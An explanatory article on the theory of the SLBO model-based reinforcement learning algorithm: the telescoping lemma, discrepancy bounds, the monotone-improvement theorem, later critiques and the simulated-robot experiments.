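# Tengyu Ma's theory of model-based reinforcement learning: the SLBO algorithm and its guarantees

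## Learning from a model of the environment, and what the model's errors cost

Stochastic Lower Bound Optimization (SLBO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018) introduced it, along with a theory of what happens when the program practises mostly in a learned model of its environment. Yuping Luo (Princeton), Huazhe Xu and Trevor Darrell (Berkeley), Yuandong Tian (Facebook AI Research), and Yuanzhi Li and Tengyu Ma (Stanford) wrote the paper and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019. Ma later extended parts of the theory to other settings.

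### States, policies and value

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, which for a simulated walking robot might consist of the positions and velocities of its joints. The learner takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The learner does not know these probabilities, which are called the true dynamics, M*. Luo and colleagues assume that the reward function is known, so the learner only has to learn the dynamics.

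A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Value depends on the dynamics as well as the policy, so we write V(s; π, M) for the value of π from state s under dynamics M, and V(π, M) for its average over the possible starting states. The learner tries to maximize V(π, M*).

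Model-free methods pursue that aim without representing M*. The learner acts, observes the rewards, shifts the policy towards the actions that earned higher rewards, and repeats. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) write in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* that the most successful of these methods estimate a direction of improvement from a batch of data and then discard the batch. They therefore need many real samples, meaning steps taken in the actual environment, and this has limited most of their applications to simulators, where steps are easy to generate.

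A model-based learner fits a model M̂ to its recorded transitions, so that M̂ predicts the next state from the current state and action. It then trains the policy in M̂ and uses the improved policy to collect more data from the real environment. This saves real samples because every recorded transition stays useful for fitting the model, and the many small policy updates use simulated steps instead of real ones. Kurutach and colleagues report that their model-based method matched the best model-free algorithms on simulated locomotion tasks with a hundredth of the samples.

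### Model exploitation

M̂ is never quite M*, and a training procedure that searches M̂ for high reward will tend to find the places where M̂ overestimates the policy's reward. For example, if the model has the friction slightly wrong in a posture the robot has rarely taken, so that thrashing about in that posture appears to propel it forward, training will produce a robot that thrashes. This is called model exploitation, where a policy scores well in the learned model by using the model's errors but does badly in reality. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned models with preference data, still describes it as the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning.

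This problem resembles ordinary overfitting, but regularization and checks on held-out data don't solve it, because they protect a model's predictions only on states from the same distribution as its training data. Kurutach and colleagues point out that policy training steers towards regions where data is scarce and the model is wrong. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) make a related complaint in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. Fitting a model normally minimizes its average prediction error, but the harm comes from any error that a policy can reach and visit repeatedly, even if the model is right 99 per cent of the time.

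According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), even a careful choice of model cannot avoid the problem altogether in most cases. The paper calls two dynamics exploitable if one policy is better than another under the first but worse under the second. It proves that, with finitely many states and actions and policies whose rule for choosing actions can change over time, any two dynamics are exploitable unless all policies rank the same under both or one of them makes every policy equally good. The theorem shows that such a reversal in ranking exists, but not that training will find it or that finding it would lose much reward.

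In practice, the model's errors sometimes do little damage. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a standard control task, over three random seeds with ten test episodes each. The differences were small, probably because the method predicts only a short way ahead, and replanning at every step may have helped too. So it is useful to know how much the errors reduce value for a particular model and policy.

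### What existed before 2018

Researchers already had a theoretical answer to that for environments with finitely many states and for linear systems. Neural-network models must extrapolate from recorded states to quite different ones, and Luo and colleagues knew of no model-based algorithm with a convergence guarantee for such models. They guarantee that, under stated conditions, no round of training makes the policy worse. This guarantee rests on an identity with two forerunners.

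The first is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. If M̂ matches every transition probability and every reward closely enough, then every policy has nearly the same value in the model as in the real environment. The accuracy required grows with the square of the number of states, so the lemma gives no useful guarantee for a robot whose joint angles vary continuously. Kearns and Singh acknowledged this limitation and left very large state spaces to future work.

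The other forerunner, Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), compares two policies in one environment. It shows that the new policy's value minus the old one's equals 1/(1 − γ) times an average advantage. The advantage of an action is how much more return it yields than the old policy's choice would, and the average is taken over the states the new policy visits and the actions it takes there. Luo and colleagues use the same kind of argument, but they hold the policy fixed and compare two dynamics.

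### The telescoping lemma

Start with a single step. In state s the policy takes action a. The model predicts a next state ŝ′, drawn from M̂, while the environment really moves to s′, drawn from M*. The one-step error is

G(s, a) = E[V(ŝ′; π, M̂)] − E[V(s′; π, M̂)].

Both terms use the value function of the learned model, so G measures prediction error in units of reward. G is zero if the model predicts that the robot will land a metre from its true position but assigns both positions the same value, but G may be large for an error of a centimetre at the edge of a staircase.

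The telescoping lemma says that the one-step errors account for the whole gap between predicted and real value:

V(π, M̂) − V(π, M*) = κ · E[G(S, A)], with κ = γ/(1 − γ).

The average is over the states S that π visits in the real environment, with actions A drawn from π. Step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, so earlier visits count for more, and the weights add up to 1. The lemma is an exact equation that holds for any policy and any pair of dynamics, including neural networks.

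To prove it, consider hybrid rollouts. Let Wⱼ be the expected discounted reward when the first j transitions follow the true dynamics and all later ones follow the model. W₀ takes place entirely in the model, so it equals the predicted value. As j grows, the switch to the model recedes into the heavily discounted future, and Wⱼ approaches the real value. The gap is therefore the sum of all the small changes along the way:

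V(π, M̂) − V(π, M*) = (W₀ − W₁) + (W₁ − W₂) + (W₂ − W₃) + …

Every intermediate W appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which is why the sum collapses like a telescope.

Now compare two neighbours, Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁. Both follow reality for j transitions, so they reach the same distribution of states, choose actions in the same way and collect the same rewards up to that point. They differ in one transition only. The next state comes from M̂ in Wⱼ and from M* in Wⱼ₊₁, and from there on both continue in the model, where the remaining reward is by definition V( · ; π, M̂). Hence

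Wⱼ − Wⱼ₊₁ = γʲ⁺¹ · E[G(Sⱼ, Aⱼ)],

where Sⱼ and Aⱼ are the state and action at step j in reality. Summing over j, and pulling out the factor γ/(1 − γ) so that the remaining weights become (1 − γ)γʲ, gives the lemma. (A reader who checks this against the paper's appendix should follow its words. The displayed formula for Wⱼ there has the two models the wrong way round.)

### A two-state example

Consider an environment with two states, "up" and "down", and no actions to choose between. The reward per step is 1 in "up" and 0 in "down", and the process never leaves "down" once it gets there. It starts in "up", and the discount factor is 0.9. The true probability of staying in "up" at each step is 0.9, but in the learned model it is 0.95.

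The value of "up" is 1/(1 − 0.9p), where p is the probability that "up" persists. The predicted value is therefore 1/0.145 ≈ 6.897 and the real value is 1/0.19 ≈ 5.263, a gap of 1.633 when calculated from the unrounded values.

The lemma gives the same number from the one-step errors. The model is right in "down", so G is zero there. In "up", the model overestimates the probability of staying by 0.05, and the state is worth 6.897, so G = 0.05 × 6.897 = 0.345. The real process spends a discounted share of 0.1/0.19 = 0.526 of its time in "up". With κ = 0.9/0.1 = 9, the result is 9 × 0.526 × 0.345 = 1.633.

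The gap closes as the hybrid rollouts take more real transitions before switching to the model. The value falls from W₀ = 6.897 to 6.586 after one real transition and 6.335 after two. Each drop is 0.81 times the one before, because the next error matters only if the real process is still in "up" (probability 0.9) and is discounted by one more step (another factor of 0.9). The first drop is 0.310, so the drops add up to 0.310/(1 − 0.81), which is the same gap of 1.633.

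A small addition turns this example into a case of model exploitation. Before the first step, the learner now chooses between "up" and a third state that pays 0.6 at every step forever. The model represents the third state exactly, so that state is worth 6 both in the model and in reality. But an error of five percentage points in a single probability makes "up" worth 6.897 in the model, while its real value is 5.263. Training inside the model therefore picks "up", the worse option.

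The example also shows how loose a worst-case bound can be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the classical bound in terms of the largest error in next-state probabilities anywhere, here 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. For this environment, the classical bound allows a gap of up to 4.5, nearly three times the true one. The classical argument in effect adds newly misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the real and modeled processes, and their bound comes to 3.103. No bound based only on the size of the error can be tighter, because a gap of exactly 3.103 occurs when "up" persists with certainty in reality and with probability 0.95 in the model. The telescoping lemma is sharper because it also uses where the errors lie, how often the policy meets them, and how much they affect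 value.

Whether the learner can get that extra information depends on which form of the identity is used. A second form, which Jamieson teaches in a University of Washington course as the "simulation lemma", uses the real value function and averages over the states visited in the model. In the example it gives 9 × 0.690 × 0.263, which is again 1.633. Both forms are true, but the learner does not have the real value function. Luo and colleagues chose the form that uses the model's value function, which the learner can compute, and averages over the states visited in reality, which real samples provide. Ma's later work on fixed datasets also starts from the telescoping lemma.

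The factor κ grows with the horizon, from 9 at γ = 0.9 to 99 at γ = 0.99, the setting Luo and colleagues used in their experiments. G can also grow with the horizon, because it is a difference of values, and values can be as large as 1/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. Together, κ and G produce the quadratic dependence on the horizon that *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes in the classical simulation lemma.

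### From value errors to prediction errors

People who fit models usually measure how far the predicted state lies from the true one, and G is not that kind of error. The first corollary connects the two. Assume that the true dynamics and the model are both deterministic, so that M̂(s, a) and M*(s, a) are single states, and that the model's value function changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. Mathematicians call such a function L-Lipschitz. Then G(s, a) is the difference in value between two states a known distance apart, so its size is at most L times that distance, and the lemma yields

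|V(π, M̂) − V(π, M*)| ≤ κL · E[‖M̂(S, A) − M*(S, A)‖].

The statement in the main text includes the factor L, but the proof in the appendix omits it from halfway through. If γ = 0.99, L = 2 and the average prediction error is 0.01, predicted and real value differ by at most 99 × 2 × 0.01 = 1.98. The error in this bound is a plain distance, whereas models are commonly fit by minimizing its square.

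The corollary gives a looser bound than the lemma because it adds up the sizes of the model's errors, whereas in the lemma, errors that overestimate the policy's return in one state can cancel errors that underestimate it in another. The corollary also relies on the Lipschitz condition, which Luo and colleagues call strong. When a walking robot is about to fall, nearly identical states can lead to very different outcomes, which makes L very large. Some real environments do not satisfy the condition with a useful L, and a learned model may fail it even when the real environment satisfies it, though Luo and colleagues suggest that a penalty during training could keep the model's value function smooth.

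A more immediate obstacle for an algorithm is that the average on the right is over the states π visits in the real environment. Each time training changes the policy, the learner would need new real samples just to evaluate the bound, and the model was supposed to reduce the need for those samples.

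## The guarantee that each round does not make the policy worse

Luo and colleagues avoid this obstacle by bounding the gap between predicted and real value only for policies close to the reference policy π_ref, which collected the current data. A policy that acts much like π_ref visits similar states, so the trajectories recorded under π_ref can approximate those of the new policy. The learner then maximizes the predicted value minus the bound, and the real value cannot fall below that difference.

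### Three requirements

Write d(π, π_ref) for the distance between two policies and δ for the largest distance the learner allows. The discrepancy bound D should meet three requirements:

- R1: V(π, M*) ≥ V(π, M̂) − D(M̂, π) for every policy π within distance δ of π_ref.
- R2: D is zero when the model is exact, that is, when M̂ = M*.
- R3: D is an average, over trajectories of π_ref in the real environment, of a known differentiable function of the model, the policy and the trajectory.

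R1 protects against model exploitation. In the earlier example, the learner had to choose between "up" and a state that gives a reward of 0.6 forever, and it wrongly chose "up" because the model overestimated its value by 1.633. Under R1, D must be at least 1.633 for "up". If D is zero for the other option, which the model represents exactly, the learner chooses correctly once it subtracts D from each prediction. R2 excludes trivial bounds, such as subtracting the largest possible value from every prediction. R3 lets the learner compute D for any number of candidate policies from one batch of real samples.

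### The meta-algorithm

In round k the learner collects data with its current policy πₖ, which serves as the reference policy. It then chooses a new policy and a new model together:

(πₖ₊₁, Mₖ₊₁) = argmax over π and M of V(π, M) − D(M, π), subject to d(π, πₖ) ≤ δ.

The D term penalizes models that predict the recorded trajectories badly. Among models that fit about equally well, the V term favours the one that predicts the most reward, a preference called optimism. If the prediction is right, the learner collects the reward, and if it is wrong, the next batch of data should expose the mistake. Earlier optimistic algorithms first construct a set of plausible models with explicit confidence intervals, which is hard for neural networks. The meta-algorithm instead subtracts the possible effect of the model's errors on value. *Maximize to Explore* (2023) later used an objective of nearly the same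 form, predicted value minus a weighted model loss, but did not limit how far the policy may move.

The main theorem says that the real value never decreases from one round to the next. It assumes R1, R2, realizability (M* is among the models the learner can represent) and an exact solution of the maximization. The proof is one line:

V(πₖ₊₁, M*) ≥ V(πₖ₊₁, Mₖ₊₁) − D(Mₖ₊₁, πₖ₊₁) ≥ V(πₖ, M*) − D(M*, πₖ) = V(πₖ, M*).

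The first inequality is R1 applied to the new policy. The second holds because the old policy paired with the true dynamics M* was one of the candidates, so the chosen pair scores at least as high. By R2, the remaining D term is zero. The learner doesn't need to know M*, and the model it picks may well be wrong.

The theorem also says that the values converge to that of a local maximum, a policy that no nearby policy beats. If the set of policies is compact, some subsequence of the policies converges to a limit π̄, and no πₖ has a higher value than π̄. Suppose a policy π′ within δ/2 of π̄ were better. Some πₜ in the sequence also lies within δ/2 of π̄, so π′ is within reach of πₜ. By R2 the pair (π′, M*) would score its full real value, which is more than π̄ earns and therefore more than the pair the learner actually chose in that round. This contradicts the exact maximization. (The step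 from δ/2 to δ uses the triangle inequality, which the distance defined below does not always obey, but continuity of the distance is enough.)

The proof uses realizability in the second inequality, which requires M* to be a candidate model. Suppose instead that the closest candidate is M°. If D limits the gap in both directions, as all the bounds below do, then by the same argument the value can fall by at most 2D(M°, πₖ) in a round. Luo and colleagues suggest that the assumption may not be far from reality, because the model only needs to be accurate along the trajectories of the optimal policy, but they list how to remove it as an open question.

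Exact optimization is also a strong assumption, because the objective is not concave when the policy and the model are neural networks. If the optimizer falls short of the maximum, the guarantee weakens by the same amount. But finding a policy-model pair that scores at least V(πₖ, M*) is enough for monotone improvement, and the learner can estimate that value by running its current policy.

### The version with finite data

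The main theorem treats D as known exactly. Theorem G.2, in the appendix, replaces it with an average over n recorded trajectories, and therefore needs R3 as well. It calls a policy a (δ, ε)-local maximum if no policy within distance δ is better by more than ε. With

n = O(B_f · p · log(B·L_f/ε)/ε²)

trajectories per round, the real value rises by at least ε/2 with high probability whenever the current policy is not yet such a maximum. Here p is the number of parameters of policy and model together, B limits their size, and B_f and L_f limit the size and the steepness of the function in R3. L_f may be exponential in the dimension, but only its logarithm counts. (Hoeffding's inequality, on which the proof relies, actually gives B_f² in place of B_f.)

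The argument is the same as the earlier one, but with sampling error. With enough trajectories, the estimated lower bound is within ε/4 of the true one for all policies and models at once. A nearby policy that is better by ε is therefore still better by at least ε/2 in the estimates, because each policy's estimate is off by at most ε/4. If no policy's total reward can exceed B_R and the first policy's is 0, the algorithm reaches a (δ, ε)-local maximum within O(B_R/ε) rounds. The guarantee needs a lot of data for neural networks, because the number of trajectories n grows in proportion to the number of parameters p, and even a small network has hundreds of thousands of parameters.

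### A bound from prediction errors

To construct a specific D, Luo and colleagues base the distance between two policies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They take the square root of the divergence between the policies' action probabilities in each state and average it over the states visited. If this average is at most δ, the two policies' distributions over states differ by at most κδ in total. The factor κ appears because one different action can change all the states that follow.

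The norm-based bound builds on the corollary from the previous section, which limits the value gap by κL times the average prediction error over the new policy's states. Replacing those states with the reference policy's costs an extra term:

|V(π, M̂) − V(π, M*)| ≤ κL · E[‖M̂(S, A) − M*(S, A)‖] + 2κ²δB.

The states S now come from π_ref, the actions A still come from π, and B is the largest norm a state can have. As before, the dynamics are deterministic and the model's value function is L-Lipschitz. The extra term should also have a factor of L, which is missing from the proof.

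This bound is a reason to fit the model by minimizing the norm of its error instead of the usual squared norm. Suppose one model is off by 0.1 everywhere, while another is exact in 98 per cent of cases and off by 1 in the rest. The mean squared errors are 0.01 and 0.02, so minimizing the squared loss would select the first model. The average errors are 0.1 and 0.02, so the first term of the bound is five times smaller for the second model. Since the average error is at most the root of the mean squared error, the bound can also be written in terms of the squared error, but it is then looser.

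With the factor L restored, the norm-based bound satisfies R1. It fails R2, because 2κ²δB remains even when the model is exact. The proof of monotone improvement then shows only that the value falls by at most this amount in each round, which is 196 when γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and B = L = 1. The proof also works with the model's largest prediction error in place of B, and the resulting bound does vanish when the model is exact. But a finite sample of trajectories is not enough to determine the largest error over all states and actions, so this version fails R3.

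The first term has a smaller problem with R3. The recorded trajectories contain actions chosen by π_ref, but the average requires actions chosen by π. A learner can correct for this by giving more weight to recorded actions that π would take more often than π_ref, provided that π_ref sometimes takes every action π would take.

### A bound from value errors

A norm also depends on how the programmer describes the state. Measuring a joint angle in degrees instead of radians changes which errors look large, although the task is the same. And an error of a given size may be harmless in one state and ruinous in another. The representation-invariant bound avoids both problems by using the one-step value error G from the telescoping lemma:

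D = κε₁ + κ²δε_max.

Here ε₁ is the average size of G over the states of π_ref, and ε_max is its largest size in any state, after averaging over the actions of π. Any one-to-one relabelling of the states leaves G unchanged, and the bound needs no Lipschitz condition. The bound satisfies R1, and it satisfies R2 because an exact model has no value errors. It fails R3 because ε_max is a maximum over states. Luo and colleagues claim only R1 and R2 for it, and they treat the second term as minor because δ can be small.

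The second term is large at ordinary settings. With γ = 0.99, κ² is 9,801. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 100. Take δ = 0.01 and ε_max = 1, so that the model's error in the value of the next state is at most one per cent of that range, even in the worst state. The second term is then 98, and a policy that the model predicts will earn the maximum of 100 has a guaranteed value of at most 2. If the current policy really earns 50, the true dynamics already guarantee 50, so the maximization cannot select a model with such an error. The theorem therefore in effect requires the optimizer to find a model that is almost exact everywhere. The paper's experiments allow a KL divergence of 0.01 in a single policy update, which corresponds to δ = 0.1 and a second term of 980. Luo and colleagues concede that the dependence on κ may be too pessimistic for real tasks, but note that similar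 analyses have the same extra factor and that it is unavoidable in the worst case.

The formula shows a possible advantage over model-free methods. The local approximation behind policy-gradient methods gets better only when the policy moves less, but in this formula a better model also reduces the penalty. If ε_max falls by a factor of 100, the policy can move 100 times as far for the same penalty.

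A refinement in the appendix measures the distance between policies by the χ² divergence and multiplies ε_max by δ^(3/2) instead of δ. The bound still depends on ε_max, and at γ = 0.99 the coefficient of ε_max is smaller than before only if δ is below about 0.01.

| Bound | R1: never too optimistic | R2: zero for an exact model | R3: can be estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-based, with B | yes, if values are Lipschitz | no | yes, with reweighted actions |
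| Norm-based, with the largest error | yes, if values are Lipschitz | yes | no |
| Representation-invariant | yes | yes | no |
| χ² refinement | yes | yes | no |

The main theorem applies to the bounds that satisfy R1 and R2, but a learner could not compute those bounds. Theorem G.2 needs a bound that meets all three requirements, and none of the bounds does.

### A later verdict, and ViOlin

Ma later doubted that these conditions could be satisfied. Dong, Yang and Ma (2022), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, call the 2018 paper the closest earlier work, but write that its conditions "likely cannot be satisfied by any parameterized models", including linear ones. They give no reason at that point, but the conflict between R2 and R3 is a plausible one.

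Their replacement, ViOlin (Virtual Ascent with Online Model Learner), drops optimism and the discrepancy bound. In each round, an online learner (an algorithm that revises its predictions as data arrives) outputs a distribution over models. The new policy maximizes the average predicted value under that distribution. Each model's loss is its squared prediction error on trajectories from the new and previous policies.

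The model should predict both the real value of a policy and how that value changes when the policy changes slightly. If the previous policy was not a local maximum of the real value, the real value has an upward slope or upward curvature there. Maximizing value in a model that reproduces this slope and curvature therefore leads to a real improvement. Dong and colleagues show that, for policies that choose actions at random, small one-step prediction errors are enough to make the model's slope and curvature accurate.

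ViOlin still assumes realizability and requires deterministic dynamics and rewards. The value function and its first two derivatives with respect to the policy's parameters must be Lipschitz in the state, and the policies must be smooth. Dong and colleagues prove that a family of problems with nonlinear dynamics and Gaussian policies meets these conditions.

The guarantee bounds local regret, the sum over T rounds of how far each policy falls short of the worst approximate local maximum. The bound is O(√(T·R_T)/ε²), where ε sets how approximate the maximum may be and R_T, the sequential Rademacher complexity, measures how flexibly the model class can fit random noise. R_T typically grows like √T, so the regret grows like T^(3/4) and the average shortfall shrinks like T^(−1/4). Halving that shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds. The bound depends on the complexity of the models, not on the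 number of policy parameters. Unlike the 2018 theorem, it allows single rounds to make the policy worse, because each round's guaranteed gain is reduced in proportion to the model's current error.

Dong and colleagues also prove two negative results for bandits, which are problems with a single step. In the first, the true reward is a linear function of an action on the unit sphere in d dimensions, but the learner considers all two-layer neural networks of width d. An optimistic learner then needs a number of samples exponential in d, because it keeps finding networks that fit the data and predict a high reward for some untried action, and each trial rules out only a tiny fraction of them. The result applies to optimism with no limit on how far the policy can move, so it does not directly refute the meta-algorithm, which moves the policy at most δ per round.

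The second result applies to every algorithm. The reward is zero except on a small cap of the sphere, and a one-layer network can represent it. Finding the global maximum to accuracy ε takes on the order of ε^(−(d−2)) samples, or about 10⁸ when ε = 0.1 and d = 10. In the worst case, a local maximum is the most that can be guaranteed for neural networks with a reasonable amount of data.

In *Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang (2022) obtains both monotone improvement and convergence to the global optimum, also without optimism. The method first optimizes a policy in the model that fits the data best, then maximizes the average value over plausible models while staying near that policy. The convergence result holds only for model classes of bounded complexity, and Zhang acknowledges that the usual measure of this complexity is exponential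 even for one-layer networks.

### Other lower bounds, and the conditions that remain

In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2022) compare the available lower bounds on real value. They rate the 2018 bound as efficient to compute but valid only near the reference policy. Calling it efficient is generous, given its maximum terms. They rate Kearns and Singh's bound as valid everywhere but computable only with finitely many states. They also write that the 2018 approach lacks a single objective for model and policy. This fits the algorithm as it was run, but the meta-algorithm maximizes one objective over both.

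Eysenbach and colleagues' own bound holds for every policy and every model. It adds a term to the logarithm of the reward to penalize transitions the real environment is unlikely to produce. A classifier trained to tell real transitions from simulated ones estimates this term, and the guarantee holds only if the classifier is optimal. The simpler of their two versions also lacks the property that R2 ensures. It need not equal the real value even at its maximum, so it can rise while the real value falls. On continuous control tasks, they left the classifier term out of the policy's reward because it hurt performance.

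Ji, Luo and colleagues object in *When to Update Your Model* (2022) that earlier discrepancy bounds do not account for the change of model between rounds. The objection is fair for algorithms that improve a policy in one fixed model, but it does not affect the main theorem, whose proof does not use the previous model. Their guarantee assumes a near-optimal policy for each model, Lipschitz values and a limit on how much the model changes at every state and action, so it also depends on a maximum over states and actions.

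Realizability has proved hard to avoid. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as universal in theories of model-based and value-based methods, where it keeps errors from growing over successive steps. *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows a wrong transition model only if its next-state probabilities differ from the true ones by at most a fixed amount at every state and action. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) drops realizability for reward and value functions but does not cover models of the dynamics. Optimism is easier to avoid. The algorithms in *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pick the best of several candidate models and act as if it were true, and they have regret guarantees for a large class of nonlinear systems.

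Most current methods that learn a model of the environment, now often called a world model, have no guarantee of monotone improvement. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) traces the problem in one common design to a mismatch between two policies, because a planner chooses the actions while the value function learns from a different policy. Once the two policies are far apart in KL divergence, the value estimates become unreliable, which the limit δ was meant to prevent. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that its own method has no such guarantee because a proof would need a small upper limit on the largest error over all states and actions, which the method's error signal does not provide.

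## SLBO as it was run, and what the experiments showed

SLBO keeps the meta-algorithm's rounds but omits most of what the proof requires. Luo and colleagues tested it on simulated robots, where it learned quickly from few real samples.

### One round of training

A round begins with 10,000 real samples. The current policy chooses the actions, and the learner adds noise to them so that the robot explores more widely. The new samples join those from all earlier rounds. The learner then goes through the following cycle 20 times:

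1. It takes 100 gradient steps on the model, each with 256 recorded transitions.
2. It updates the policy 40 times, using data simulated in the current model.

SLBO updates the policy with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a model-free method that limits how far each update can move the policy, here to a KL divergence of 0.01. TRPO treats the learned model as though it were the real environment. At the listed batch size of 4,000 simulated steps per update, the 800 updates in a round use 3.2 million simulated steps, or 320 for every real one. After 100 rounds, SLBO has used a million real steps.

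The model is a single neural network with two hidden layers of 500 units, whereas Kurutach and colleagues had used an ensemble, meaning several models trained separately on the same data. SLBO's network predicts the change in the state, and its loss covers two steps at a time. Suppose the robot really moved from s₀ to s₁ and then to s₂. The model predicts ŝ₁ from s₀, and then ŝ₂ from its own prediction ŝ₁, with the recorded actions both times. The loss is

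½ · ( ‖(ŝ₁ − s₀) − (s₁ − s₀)‖ + ‖(ŝ₂ − ŝ₁) − (s₂ − s₁)‖ ).

For example, suppose a joint moves from 0 to 1 and then to 2, while the model predicts 1.1 and then 2.1. The first predicted change is off by 0.1 and the second is exactly right, so the loss, which averages the two errors, is 0.05. Because the second prediction starts from the predicted 1.1, the model is trained on the kind of slightly wrong input it receives whenever it simulates more than one step.

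The loss uses unsquared norms, in line with the norm-based bound. SLBO rescales every entry of the state to a common range of variation so that the units of the state do not distort the norm. Luo and colleagues found that without the rescaling, a few entries with large values dominate the loss.

SLBO also adds an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the actions random, to the policy's objective. Luo and colleagues think it helps exploration and makes the collected data more varied. They switch it off halfway through training because it may hurt performance later on.

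### What SLBO leaves out of the theory

In place of the meta-algorithm's objective, V(π, M) − D(M, π), SLBO works with

V(π, sg(M)) − λ · loss(M),

where sg stands for "stop gradient". The learner treats M as fixed when it improves the first term.

SLBO has no limit δ on how far the new policy can be from the last one. TRPO restricts each update, but 800 updates in a row can take the policy far from the one that collected the data. Luo and colleagues justify leaving out the limit by their experience that the model was accurate in a large enough neighbourhood of the current policy.

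SLBO also drops optimism. With the gradient stopped, the model learns only from its prediction errors and never shifts towards dynamics that promise more reward. Luo and colleagues observed that the optimistic version could make the optimization unstable and did not generally improve performance. (ViOlin dropped optimism too, but because of the number of samples it can require.)

The stopped gradient has another effect, which matters more for the guarantee. The value term now trains only the policy and the loss trains only the model, so λ no longer balances the two. Nothing penalizes the policy for the model's errors, so a policy that exploits the model looks like an improvement, which D was meant to prevent in the meta-algorithm.

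The theorem on monotone improvement therefore does not cover SLBO, and despite its name the algorithm does not maximize a proven lower bound. It takes the general scheme and the unsquared norm from the theory. Luo and colleagues believe a cleaner version that uses optimism exists.

### Alternation as a guard against overfitting

Luo and colleagues attribute SLBO's advantage over standard model-based methods to its alternation between model and policy updates. A standard method trains the policy for a long time in one fixed model, so the policy can learn to exploit that model's errors. SLBO updates the model after every 40 policy updates, so an error that the policy has begun to exploit may be gone in the next cycle. Luo and colleagues compare this to stochastic gradient descent, where random sampling reduces overfitting in supervised learning. They also describe the successive models within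 a round as a kind of ensemble.

To test the idea, Luo and colleagues built model-based TRPO (MB-TRPO), which finishes fitting the model before it starts training the policy. SLBO learned faster and reached higher scores. The tuning runs were also consistent with the explanation that long training in a fixed model leads to overfitting. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MB-TRPO did best with 200 policy updates per round, while SLBO did best with 800, the most they tried for either.

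The comparison shows that alternation helps, but it does not show why. The successive models are versions of one network trained on the same data, so they probably share more of their errors than separately trained models would. Even with alternation, SLBO's policy overfitted to the model in the first several rounds, and Luo and colleagues note that fewer policy updates at that stage would speed up learning.

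### Results on five simulated robots

The main experiments used five locomotion tasks from the rllab benchmark: Swimmer, Half Cheetah, Walker, Ant and Humanoid. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, longer than in most earlier model-based work, and Luo and colleagues averaged the results over 10 random seeds. They compared SLBO with MB-TRPO and with two model-free methods, TRPO and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). TRPO was trained in the real environment. SAC reuses old data and was the most sample-efficient model-free method at the time.

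With one million real samples, SLBO learned faster than all three and finished with higher scores. It matched or beat what TRPO achieved with eight million.

SLBO did significantly worse on four of the five tasks when its loss used squared norms. This is the best case of the theory predicting an experimental result, even though the theorem does not cover the algorithm. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) gives another reason to distrust squared errors. It compares ways of training models on five control tasks and reports that mean squared error, over one step or several, poorly predicts how well a planner will do with the model. It does not settle whether the unsquared norm predicts this better.

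Training the model on two or four steps at a time could improve on single-step training, but eight steps could hurt. A larger entropy bonus led to faster learning and higher rewards.

Luo and colleagues also ran SLBO, SAC and TRPO for four million real samples. SLBO stayed ahead on four tasks, but SAC overtook it on Ant after two million. SLBO relies on TRPO to train its policy, and TRPO almost stops improving after eight million steps, so Luo and colleagues did not expect SLBO to go far beyond the level TRPO reaches by then. They suggest a better policy optimizer might be needed.

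Some experimental choices favoured SLBO. Luo and colleagues tuned the number of prediction steps, the entropy bonus and the number of policy updates on Ant, then used the same values on every task, while TRPO ran with standard settings. The results on the other four tasks are therefore more convincing than those on Ant. Luo and colleagues also removed all contact information from the observations and the penalty for contact forces from the reward, and added the velocity of the robot's centre of mass to the state so that the learner could compute the reward. Because of these changes, the scores cannot be compared with published scores on the unmodified tasks.

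The comparison with SAC is the weakest. SAC's developers recommend a policy network with 256 units per hidden layer, but Luo and colleagues gave SAC the same policy network as SLBO, with 32 units per hidden layer, to make the comparison fair. SAC's value networks kept their 256 units, but SAC might still have done better with the recommended policy network.

### How the scores held up

Zhou, Li and Wang (2020), in *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization*, compared SLBO with their own method, POMBU, which trains an ensemble and holds back policy changes where its value estimates are uncertain. On a version of Half Cheetah with 200-step episodes and 200,000 real samples, SLBO came second with a return of 704. POMBU reached 852, SAC 615, and ME-TRPO, the ensemble method of Kurutach and colleagues, 483. SAC's best result with about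 a million samples was 741, so SLBO came close with a fifth of the data. SLBO was also fast for a model-based method, taking 3.9 hours of computing against 12 for POMBU, though SAC took less than one.

SLBO did much worse with episodes of 1,000 steps. The table gives returns after 200,000 real samples, with standard deviations. Zhou and colleagues took some of these figures from the independent benchmark of model-based methods that Wang and colleagues published in 2019.

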